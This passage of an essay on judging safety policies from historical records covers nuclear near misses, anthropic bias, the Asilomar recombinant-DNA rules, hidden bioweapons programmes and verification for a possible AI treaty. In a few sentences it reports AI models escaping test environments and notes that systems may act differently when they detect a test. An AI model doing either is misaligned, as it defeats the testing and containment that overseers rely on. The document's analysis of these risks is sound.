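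Even this evidence can be misleading because checks are seldom independent. In a crisis, everyone in the chain of command may be expecting an attack, so the same fear can weaken all the checks at once. Safeguards can also create dangers. In a 1993 book on nuclear accidents, Sagan described how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an American base shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. A wiring error at one of them, in Wisconsin, sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed planes as if war had begun.

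A drop in near misses after a policy is adopted could still help to evaluate it, since changes in a fairly common event are easier to detect. But governments often keep near misses secret. The B-59 story became widely known only at a conference in Havana in 2002, 40 years after it happened. Recent decades may therefore look safer than they were, for the same reason that OpenAI's list of incidents made recent months look safer. Close study of near misses can still suggest what needs fixing. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) examines how relations between institutions brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1962 over fairly minor gains, which is useful to know even if nobody can say how likely the war was.

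### The survivors' record

An extreme catastrophe creates an additional problem, because it would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, examined the resulting selection effect. They call P the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Since only survivors can look back, the chance that they find a catastrophe in their past is:

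PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If 1,000 planets like the earth each had a 50 per cent chance of a terrible volcanic eruption, and humanity had a 10 per cent chance of surviving one, people would survive on all of the roughly 500 planets without an eruption and on about 50 of the 500 with one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or about 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their records. Historians who took those records as typical would put the risk at 9 per cent when it was really 50 per cent. Ćirković and colleagues call the catastrophes that survivors cannot see in their own past the "anthropic shadow".

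The size of the error depends on how deadly the catastrophe is. This table keeps its true probability at 50 per cent.

| Chance that humanity survives the catastrophe (Q) | Share of surviving worlds with a catastrophe in their past |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the first row, every surviving world has a clean record, however high the risk was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates of such a risk that rely on our own history. They apply this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees reasoned that particle accelerators were unlikely to destroy the world, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years and the earth and moon were still there. But if one of those collisions had destroyed the earth, nobody would be here to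 make the argument.

Evidence from beyond our own history can avoid the problem. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth formed fairly late compared with other planets. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should live on planets that formed early. From this they estimated that the most extreme of these disasters, a collapse of the vacuum, happens less than once in a billion years.

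### Objections, and how far the shadow reaches

One objection is that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose 1,000 planets each face a 90 per cent risk of a catastrophe that nobody would survive, and another 1,000 each face a 10 per cent risk. About 100 planets in the first group and 900 in the second would survive. No survivor would have seen a catastrophe, but one who doesn't know which group her planet belongs to should think it nine times as likely to be in the second group as in the first.

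Ćirković and colleagues' formula takes our existence as given, while this objection treats it as evidence. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right, especially for a single planet that was not chosen at random from a larger group.

Another objection is that survivorship bias may have little effect in practice. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that the risk was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this estimate much. Their conclusions do not cover nuclear war, because our ancestors never faced it.

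The shadow is probably faint for nuclear war. Ćirković and colleagues list nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence, but their analysis mostly concerns natural disasters. A war with a few weapons would leave most people alive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine. Even then, more than a billion people would be alive and know that it had happened. Q in the formula is the chance that humanity survives, not the share of people who do, so for nuclear war Q is probably close to 100 per cent and the correction is small.

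The shadow would be larger if we thought of ourselves as picked at random from everyone who might be alive. Suppose that a war has a 50 per cent chance of happening and kills three quarters of humanity. Then only 20 per cent of the people alive afterwards, counted across all the possible worlds, would have such a war in their past. Whether to reason this way is part of the same philosophical dispute. However that dispute is resolved, the main weakness of the record is that 81 years is a short time in which to observe a rare event.

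### Technologies whose worst outcome has not happened

The same arithmetic applies to any technology whose worst outcome has not yet happened, and most have shorter records than nuclear weapons. Genetic engineering has gone about 50 years without a known catastrophe, which by the 95 per cent standard is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 6 per cent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53 per cent. That limit holds only if the systems of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026. If newer systems are more dangerous, the early years are even weaker evidence about the present risk.

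The absence of an AI catastrophe so far therefore does not show that fears about AI are exaggerated, or that AI companies' safety policies have prevented a catastrophe. The record is short and cannot be used to infer what would have happened otherwise.

Less serious incidents are common enough to study, but like nuclear near misses, they can support either optimism or pessimism. Digi24 notes that models from several companies have escaped their test environments without causing large-scale harm so far. The incidents may have been minor because the remaining safeguards held, or because the models were not yet capable of anything worse. To decide between these explanations, investigators would have to establish what stopped each incident and whether the same barrier would stop a more capable model.

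If the feared outcome is human extinction, the anthropic shadow also applies in full, because anyone able to look back on the past century would necessarily find that humanity had survived it. On Leslie's view, a century without extinction would still be some evidence of safety, while on the stricter view it would be none.

A government considering an AI hotline could learn more from how often leaders used the nuclear hotline, what they misunderstood before they called, and whether a call would have reached anyone able to stop the danger. It can't learn much from the number of years without a nuclear war since that hotline was set up in 1963.

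## What biotechnology's record shows about self-restraint and treaties

Genetic engineering has also gone decades without a known catastrophe, but its history offers better evidence about the danger than the nuclear record does, because biologists could run small experiments that have no equivalent for nuclear war, such as feeding a suspect piece of DNA to mice.

According to the usual story, molecular biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974, met the next year to agree on safety rules, and carried on without a disaster. Many people conclude from this that scientists can govern themselves.

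### From a phone call to federal rules

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg about an experiment. Berg's group was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA, and was considering putting the result into *E. coli*. Pollack feared that this might spread cancer, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it issued its first rules for such experiments.

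By 1973 researchers could join DNA from very different organisms to make what they called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA from plasmids (small loops of bacterial DNA) or from other viruses. Berg writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed the moratorium.

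In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that they were excited about the new methods but also terrified of creating new diseases by accident. They disagreed sharply about what to do. James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the strict categories that one panel proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked that panel's members who among them had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that an accident might bring and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day they agreed that work should resume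 under safeguards, and only four or five people raised their hands against the final statement.

A new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to one where scientists work through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required biological containment, the use of microbes unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, which had gained support at Asilomar. Some experiments remained forbidden. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones altogether, and it relaxed the rules further over the next few years.

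"Self-government" is therefore only a partial description. Scientists warned of the risks and wrote most of the rules, but a federal agency made those rules a condition of its grants. Some local governments went further. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to research at Harvard and MIT that needed the higher containment levels. A board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor heard more than 75 hours of testimony before recommending that the research go ahead.

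### Good precautions or a small hazard

No disaster followed, which might mean that the precautions worked. It might also mean that the experiments were never very dangerous.

| | Precautions effective | Precautions useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Large hazard** | No disaster | Disaster |
| **Small hazard** | No disaster | No disaster |

The hazard could have been large or small, and the precautions effective or useless. The clean record counts against only one of these four combinations, a large hazard with useless precautions. It gives no reason to think that a large hazard was well controlled rather than that a small hazard needed little control.

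Berg's 2004 retrospective essay supports the view that the hazard was small. He recalls that some scientists in the 1970s thought the new organisms posed no risk at all, and says the overwhelming assessment now is that they were right. Yet he also credits the Asilomar conference with "identifying, evaluating and ultimately mitigating the perceived risks", even though there was very little actual risk to mitigate if those scientists were right.

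To separate the two explanations, we need situations in which the precautions were absent or much weaker.

| Situation | Expected if precautions had prevented a disaster | Expected if the hazard was small | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People received a suspect virus with no precautions | More disease | No change | No sign of extra cancer among several million people |
| Researchers gave viral DNA to animals | Ready infection | Little or no infection | Weak infection by injection, none by mouth |
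| The NIH relaxed its rules | More accidents | No change | No documented harm |

The people in the first row had received polio vaccine in the late 1950s, before anyone knew that some batches contained SV40. Experts reviewed the evidence at an earlier meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 and found no change in the rate or type of cancer, although they wanted a fuller study. The vaccine caused a far larger exposure than any laboratory accident could have, but it contained the natural virus, and the fear in 1974 was that a new combination would behave differently.

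Animal experiments came closer to testing that fear. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) studied the DNA of polyoma, another virus that causes tumours in rodents. Injected DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, and animals that ate the DNA did not become infected. This was good evidence about the hazard itself, because the researchers had removed every barrier between the DNA and the animals. But it covered only one virus, and DNA alone differs from a living bacterium that carries it.

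These results appeared in March 1979, a few months after the NIH had relaxed its rules, and the agency did not propose a full programme of risk experiments until that April. The 1978 decision relied more on expert judgement than on experiments. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists had agreed that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Talbot says risk experiments supported some of the changes to the guidelines, but the process he describes also included public hearings, hundreds of pages of documents and 170 letters of comment.

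The historian Susan Wright argued in 1994 that politics explains the relaxation better than science. She pointed out that much remained uncertain while a growing industry and fear of foreign competition pushed governments to loosen the controls. If she is right, the NIH may have relaxed its rules before it had enough evidence. But the following years would then be a better test of the hazard, because officials would have loosened the rules partly for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the experiments were.

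A simple calculation shows how informative those years could be. Suppose that one uncontained experiment in 100,000 would start an outbreak and that strict containment prevents 99 outbreaks in 100. (The figures are illustrative.) If laboratories do 10,000 experiments a year under strict rules, the expected number of outbreaks is:

10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 0.001 a year

If they do a million experiments a year without containment, it is:

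1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 a year

Under strict rules, a hazard of this size could go unnoticed for centuries. Without them, people would probably notice it within months.

Berg writes that scientists did hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years without incident. Even 100 million such experiments would put the average risk below about 3 in 100 million per experiment, by the arithmetic used for nuclear war. A small hazard is therefore by far the more likely explanation for the lack of incidents in routine work, which makes up most of the total.

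This conclusion doesn't extend to every experiment. The NIH relaxed its rules selectively, so the later record mostly concerns work that reviewers already thought safe. Precautions may have mattered a great deal for the few experiments that stayed under tight control, and nobody has removed those controls to find out. K-12's weakness is one reason the hazard was small, but the guidelines counted its use as a form of biological containment. Laboratories had used K-12 for decades before Asilomar, so many would probably have chosen it anyway, but without the guidelines some might have tried hardier microbes.

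### Whether caution was a mistake

Fredrickson argues that a small hazard would not show that the moratorium was an overreaction. He would judge the decision without considering either the harm that never appeared or the benefits that did, because nobody at Asilomar could have known about them.

His rule is right for judging whether the scientists acted sensibly, since that depends only on what they could have known in 1975, but wrong for judging what their precautions prevented, which requires all the later evidence. A government that wants to copy the policy needs to answer both questions, because a sensible pause may have prevented nothing, and a rash decision may turn out well.

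In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg recalled that he had deferred his own experiments until he could be sure that the risk was nonexistent. No amount of research could meet that standard, because a clean record can show that a risk is small but not that it is zero. The conference in effect adopted a more practical standard, letting most work continue, matching containment to the suspected danger and leaving room for the rules to change. Researchers also gave up little, because the general pause lasted only about seven months.

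The meeting had aims beyond safety. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) reports that in 1974 David Baltimore, one of the organisers, described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. Berg counts public trust and the absence of restrictive national legislation among the meeting's achievements. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in the session that ended in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house.

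Whether Asilomar deserves credit for this depends on what Congress would have done without it. If a journalist had discovered the experiments and the scientists had seemed to be hiding them, legislators might have passed a much harsher law. But the scientists' own warnings also helped frighten the public, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations after the conference. Without those warnings, legislators might not have introduced the bills at all.

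### The narrow agenda and its defenders

Historians have criticised Asilomar for leaving out too many questions and too many people. Charles Weiner, whom Stevens and Newman quote, wrote that the meeting excluded larger ethical issues such as human genetic intervention and discussed "the means, not the ends". According to Inf'OGM (2025), Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who took part, made a similar complaint the same year. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science, argued in 2015 that Asilomar's remembered success has encouraged the idea that scientists should decide which risks deserve public attention, while the law trails behind them.

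The guest list supports part of this criticism. Berg chose the final invitees himself, and almost all were leading molecular biologists. Public interest groups took no part, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes. Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, regretted that nobody had invited ecologists.

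Berg argues in defence that three days were barely enough for the question the scientists had raised, which was whether their next experiments might make people ill. Gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, and he thought society could deal with them when they arrived. He also points out that journalists made up more than 10 per cent of the conference's participants and could criticise whatever they liked afterwards.

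This is persuasive as an account of laboratory safety. A wider agenda would probably not have made *E. coli* safer, although more specialists in infectious disease might have shown sooner that the danger was small. But Hurlbut and Weiner are mainly concerned with who decides what biotechnology is for, and the absence of epidemics is not evidence of success by that measure.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried a broader approach, bringing 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers included early-career researchers and indigenous organisations and divided the discussion into five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, organisms released outside the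 laboratory, and the future of the field.

The participants did not issue a joint statement. Over the next three months, groups of them wrote 27 short appeals, which they called entreaties, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One condemns biological weapons, another deals with the risks of releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and a third proposes safeguards for AI tools in biology. Each needed support from only 10 per cent of attendees, or about 30 people, so an entreaty may not represent the majority view.

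Critics still found the event too narrow. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported on an open statement in which campaigners and academics challenged the event's democratic legitimacy. Stevens and Newman, who sit on the board of a group that campaigns on biotechnology, complained that the agenda again left out human genetic engineering.

In 1975 the scientists had stopped their own experiments and needed an agreement to start again, while in 2025 most participants could go back to work whatever the meeting decided. That difference alone might explain why the earlier meeting produced a single set of rules. The 2025 meeting's broader scope might also have made agreement harder. Berg had predicted something like this in 2004, when he wrote that a similar conference on embryo research or modified crops would end in acrimony.

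### The treaty that seemed to be working

The organisers of the 1975 conference left out biological warfare. According to Rice University, people then thought the matter had been largely settled by the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had helped to negotiate it and was among the first to sign. At the end of the conference, a spokesman for the Soviet scientists said that the scientific community could still be united in a politically divided world.

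By then the Soviet government was secretly expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the programme's scale only from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the treaty violation in 1992.

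In 1985, no member of the Biological Weapons Convention had admitted to having a weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to find one. An evaluator relying on the official record would have reported that the Soviet Union was complying fully, when it was seriously violating the treaty.

Most of the difficulties with nuclear history, such as wrongly crediting the Non-Proliferation Treaty for restraint that had other causes, concern Y₀, the outcome without the policy. The evaluator of 1985 is also wrong about Y₁, the outcome with the policy, because she does not know what is happening under the biological weapons treaty. Even a perfect estimate of Y₀ would not correct her conclusion.

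A ban can make the outcome harder to measure, because it gives governments a reason to hide what they used to do openly. Suppose that, in a hypothetical case, ten states have weapons programmes before a ban and outsiders know of eight. After the ban, one state gives up its programme and nine continue, but outsiders know of only two. The number of known programmes falls by six, although only one has ended. Campbell and Ross would have called this a problem of instrumentation, like the change in who kept the Prussian suicide records.

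The evaluator would have had some warning, because the American government suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk and publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. But the same government also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia, and several scientists concluded that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings. An outsider in 1985 could reasonably have distrusted both accusations, though the one about Sverdlovsk was correct.

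The discovery of the Soviet programme corrected the record of compliance but did not show what effect the treaty had. Without the convention, the Soviet Union might have run the same programme more openly, or a larger one, and other countries might have started their own. The treaty's effect on the United States is also hard to judge, because President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The treaty did not cause that decision, but it may have made the decision harder for later presidents to reverse.

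Hidden failure is a smaller problem for the recombinant DNA record. Hospitals would probably have noticed a large epidemic of a new disease, even if they couldn't trace it to a laboratory. A few infections among laboratory workers could have escaped notice, so the phrase "no documented hazard" in Berg's essay is better evidence against a disaster than against minor accidents. The Soviet Union, by contrast, worked hard to conceal its programme. A clean record is most informative when a failure would quickly become obvious to people with no reason to hide it.

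### A pause in funding and the birth of edited children

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for certain experiments that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Several safety lapses at federal laboratories that year had embarrassed officials, and scientists had been arguing about the risks of such research since 2011. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed 10 to continue. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a new system for reviewing proposals.

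The pause gained time for a review. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, advisers held public meetings, and the new review system followed. The pause did not stop the experiments for good, though few officials had promised that. The most important aim would have been to make an accidental pandemic less likely, and there is almost no evidence of whether the pause did so. So few projects stopped that the chance of an accident in any of them may have been tiny even without the pause. Researchers elsewhere could also carry on with other money, so counting the American projects that stopped would overstate any reduction in the worldwide risk.

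Stevens and Newman cite Covid-19 as a sign that self-regulation has failed. Their argument holds only if the pandemic began in a laboratory, which remains disputed. The programme of the 2025 meeting referred to continuing ambiguity about the virus's origin. Even if a laboratory origin were proven, it would not show what the American pause achieved. Investigators would still have to establish whether the accident involved the kind of work the pause covered.

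Gene-edited children are a clearer case, because a single birth breaks a rule against them. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit that Berg and Baltimore presented as the successor to Asilomar concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. Neither condition had been met when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in November 2018. A third edited child was born in 2019. Scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

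The consensus of 2015 was violated within three years, so it failed if success requires that nobody violate it. It looks much better if a few violations are acceptable, because hardly any of the many laboratories that could have violated it are known to have done so. However, violations could be rare for other reasons. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so there is little demand for editing. Clinics also have good reasons to fear lawsuits and dangerous mistakes.

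The number of known gene-edited births is a minimum. The world learned of the twins because a journalist investigated and the scientist wanted recognition, but someone who wanted only the child would have kept quiet. The professional consensus also had no direct way to stop anyone, whereas the NIH could withhold grants and the Chinese state could imprison people. If edited births remain rare after 2018, the prison sentence may deserve as much credit as the consensus.

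### Whether biological risk is a useful comparison for AI

People who want to make AI safer have borrowed heavily from biology. The AI company Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, and the 2025 appeal on AI proposes similar tiers of access to biological data. David Manheim, who works on both biological and AI risk, argues against the general comparison between them in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*.

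His first reason is that a pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences, whereas an AI system could do harm through computers, power grids, courts, markets or politics. He also thinks society is much better prepared for disease. Health systems are enormous, governments have banned biological weapons, and researchers tend to follow long-established laboratory rules because these protect their own health. When he wrote, AI had no comparable standards and no body to receive incident reports, and many AI researchers opposed safeguards. Governments have since begun to require some reporting, which weakens the contrast.

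Some readers of *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* questioned its biology. One pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood. Manheim replied that biologists at least have accepted ways of finding answers, such as laboratory tests followed by clinical trials. In another reply, a reader suggested that cyber security was a closer parallel to biological security, for example in screening orders for synthetic DNA.

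The most important objection was that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are analogous in general. A commenter said that he and Manheim are nearly identical in a conversation about anatomy, but probably not in one about films. Likewise, a difference between AI and pathogens matters only if an argument depends on it. The commenter added that people cannot explain anything new without comparing it to something familiar.

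Manheim largely accepted this and offered to soften the title to say that the analogy is "often" unhelpful. He did not object to saying that Covid-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially. He still opposed sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens, because in his experience people who make them ignore the details. The commenter was right on the principle, and by the end the two disagreed mostly about how careless readers are.

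Manheim also makes causal claims about biology that need checking. He says that decades of effort have greatly reduced laboratory accidents, and that recent breaches of the weapons ban have been few, small and unsuccessful. An observer in 1985 might have said the same about the ban. Both claims may be true, but the number of known failures is weak evidence for either. Laboratories have reasons not to report accidents, and governments have stronger reasons to hide weapons.

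His reply about immunology points to a more serious difficulty for AI. He argues that nobody can verify that an AI system works or is safe without deploying it. This is too strong, since companies first test their systems in closed environments, although OpenAI's agents have got out of them. An AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test, which a mouse that eats viral DNA cannot do. And its developers may replace it within months, whereas K-12 will be much the same bacterium next year. Without tests that avoid both problems, a quiet period in AI will be harder to explain than the one that followed Asilomar.

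## Whether a known cause carries over to a new technology

A policy that worked for one technology can still fail for another, even when we know why it worked. Chemists understand how salt melts ice on a road, but it works at −5°C and not at −30°C, however often it has worked on milder nights. Even if historians knew exactly what nuclear inspections or laboratory rules had achieved, a government that wanted to copy them for AI would have to ask whether the effect depended on something that AI lacks.

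### Which likenesses matter

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed laying out an analogy as a table, with one column for each of the things compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) combines her table with an older distinction by John Maynard Keynes between known likenesses, known differences and features that nobody has yet been able to check in the new case. For an AI counterpart to the IAEA, the table might begin like this:

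| | Nuclear safeguards | An inspectorate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make | The most advanced models require specialised chips, which few companies can make |
| Known likeness | A nuclear war could be a catastrophe | Many experts fear a catastrophe from AI |
| Known difference | Nuclear material is radioactive | Chips are not |
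| Unknown | A bomb still requires kilograms of material | Will dangerous AI still require thousands of chips? |
| Inference | Inspectors can detect violations | Inspectors could detect violations |

Counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences can give the wrong answer, because a likeness can weaken the conclusion of an analogy. The encyclopedia gives an example: microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps Mars has had life too. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But the extra likeness is the cold, which makes life harder, so it weakens the case for life on Mars today.

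Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the outcome in the old case. She also ruled out analogies in which the two cases differ in an essential property. The encyclopedia considers both conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed 12 similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that lightning would also be attracted to metal points. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal link between the 12 similarities and this attraction. But Franklin proposed an experiment to test his guess, and such a test is seldom possible with a treaty.

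The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two more flexible requirements in 2010. In the old case, there must be a clear connection between the similarities and the outcome. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. In the table, the scarcity of the key input meets the first requirement because it gives inspectors something to count. The threat of catastrophe does not help inspectors find anything, but it may help explain why governments let them in, so it matters if the question is whether states would join.

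John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad. According to *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020), he holds that each inference depends on a local fact about the things compared. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this gives little guidance when nobody yet knows the local fact. The two views lead to much the same policy work, because under either one someone has to find out how the safeguards functioned.

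### Averaging over kinds of case

Statisticians can be more exact when they know how an effect varies. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the doctors can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average these results using New York's mix of ages:

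P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every kind z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means someone imposes treatment x, z is the kind of case (an age group, in this example), and the star marks the new setting.

Now suppose that inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations when the key input is easy to track and 30 per cent when it is not. (All the figures for inspections here are illustrative.) In the past, 80 per cent of violations involved a trackable input:

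0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

With a new technology, only 10 per cent do:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%

The inspectors are as skilled as before and their past record is accurate, but a government that expected them to catch 78 per cent again would be badly disappointed.

The formula works only if the kinds are the right ones. In a variant of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't affect the treatment but tend to go with age, and New Yorkers might acquire them earlier in life. People with the same skills would then differ in age between the two cities, so averaging by skill would give the wrong answer. Similarly, inspectors may have done well with trackable inputs because the states holding those inputs happened to be cooperative. If so, the 90 per cent would not apply to a trackable input in a hostile state.

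The policy may also change the mix of violations, because violators may respond to inspections by switching to inputs that are harder to track. The average catch rate must then reflect the mix after inspections begin. If the share of trackable violations had fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, the inspectors would have caught only 54 per cent of all violations.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to list threats to a conclusion because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". They want researchers to state which causal processes they assume are the same in both settings, so that others can challenge the assumption. A sceptic likewise has to name a difference between AI and uranium that affects how inspections work.

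### Kinds of case that nobody has seen

The formula requires a past result for every kind of case that occurs in the new setting. This is the condition of overlap. Suppose that 10 per cent of violations with the new technology involve a trackable input, 20 per cent involve an untrackable one and 70 per cent are of a kind that no inspector has ever faced. The familiar kinds contribute:

0.1 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 15%

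The inspectors might catch none of the unfamiliar violations or all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent.

*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) shows that when an experiment leaves out a group, the possible error in applying its result more widely depends on how large that group is and how differently it responds. The paper's example is an experiment in northern Uganda, where the government gave cash grants to randomly chosen groups of young adults. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours per person, but the estimate for the rest of the region was 207 hours after adjustment for differences in age, education and other recorded traits. Everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so it included nobody who lacked the drive to apply. Adjusting for drive as well would not solve this problem, even if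 drive could be measured perfectly.

Data about familiar cases cannot show whether a cause will have the same effect in a new one. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) gives the example of HIV trials that admitted only patients whose immune-cell counts were above, or below, a certain level. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment's effect varied among those patients, it could still vary in many different ways among the patients who were excluded.

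Theory can sometimes narrow the range. If the unfamiliar violations are at least as hard to catch as those with untrackable inputs, the inspectors will catch at most 30 per cent of them, and the overall rate will lie between 15 and 36 per cent. Evidence that they are that hard to catch has to come from understanding the new technology, because by assumption nobody has inspected it.

### What makes nuclear safeguards work

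The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check those declarations with measurements, cameras and seals.

Several properties of uranium and plutonium make this possible. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one of them. They do not vanish, so if a plant's records show less material leaving than arriving, someone has to explain the shortfall. Both also leave traces, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium in samples from three undeclared sites in Iran. Uranium's enrichment level also helps indicate its purpose, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

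AI chips share some of these properties. Companies train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories make these chips, and inspectors could count them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each advanced chip an identity number and tracking it in a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inspections of chip factories to check that they are not making or selling chips in secret.

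But chips are not radioactive, so border radiation detectors would not catch a smuggler carrying them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The more serious difference is that a chip's presence reveals little about its use, as AI Impacts noted of data centres. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore have inspectors continuously verify how chips are used. If they could not do this reliably, the chips would have to be switched off, which is much easier to check.

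Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. Of three that she discusses in detail, she rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting by companies a medium rating. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which comes closest to nuclear accounting, gets a low rating because no authority exists to demand it, so the obstacle is a missing institution rather than the nature of chips.

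Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, have no nuclear counterpart. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so an inventory of hardware would not reveal the theft the way an inventory of plutonium could. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors might therefore detect a forbidden training run but be unable to contain the resulting model.

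The nuclear record is informative about only some of the ways an AI agreement could be broken. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how often nuclear inspectors have missed violations. The table pairs its findings with possible violations of an AI agreement.

| Violation of an AI agreement | Closest nuclear violation | Inspectors' record |
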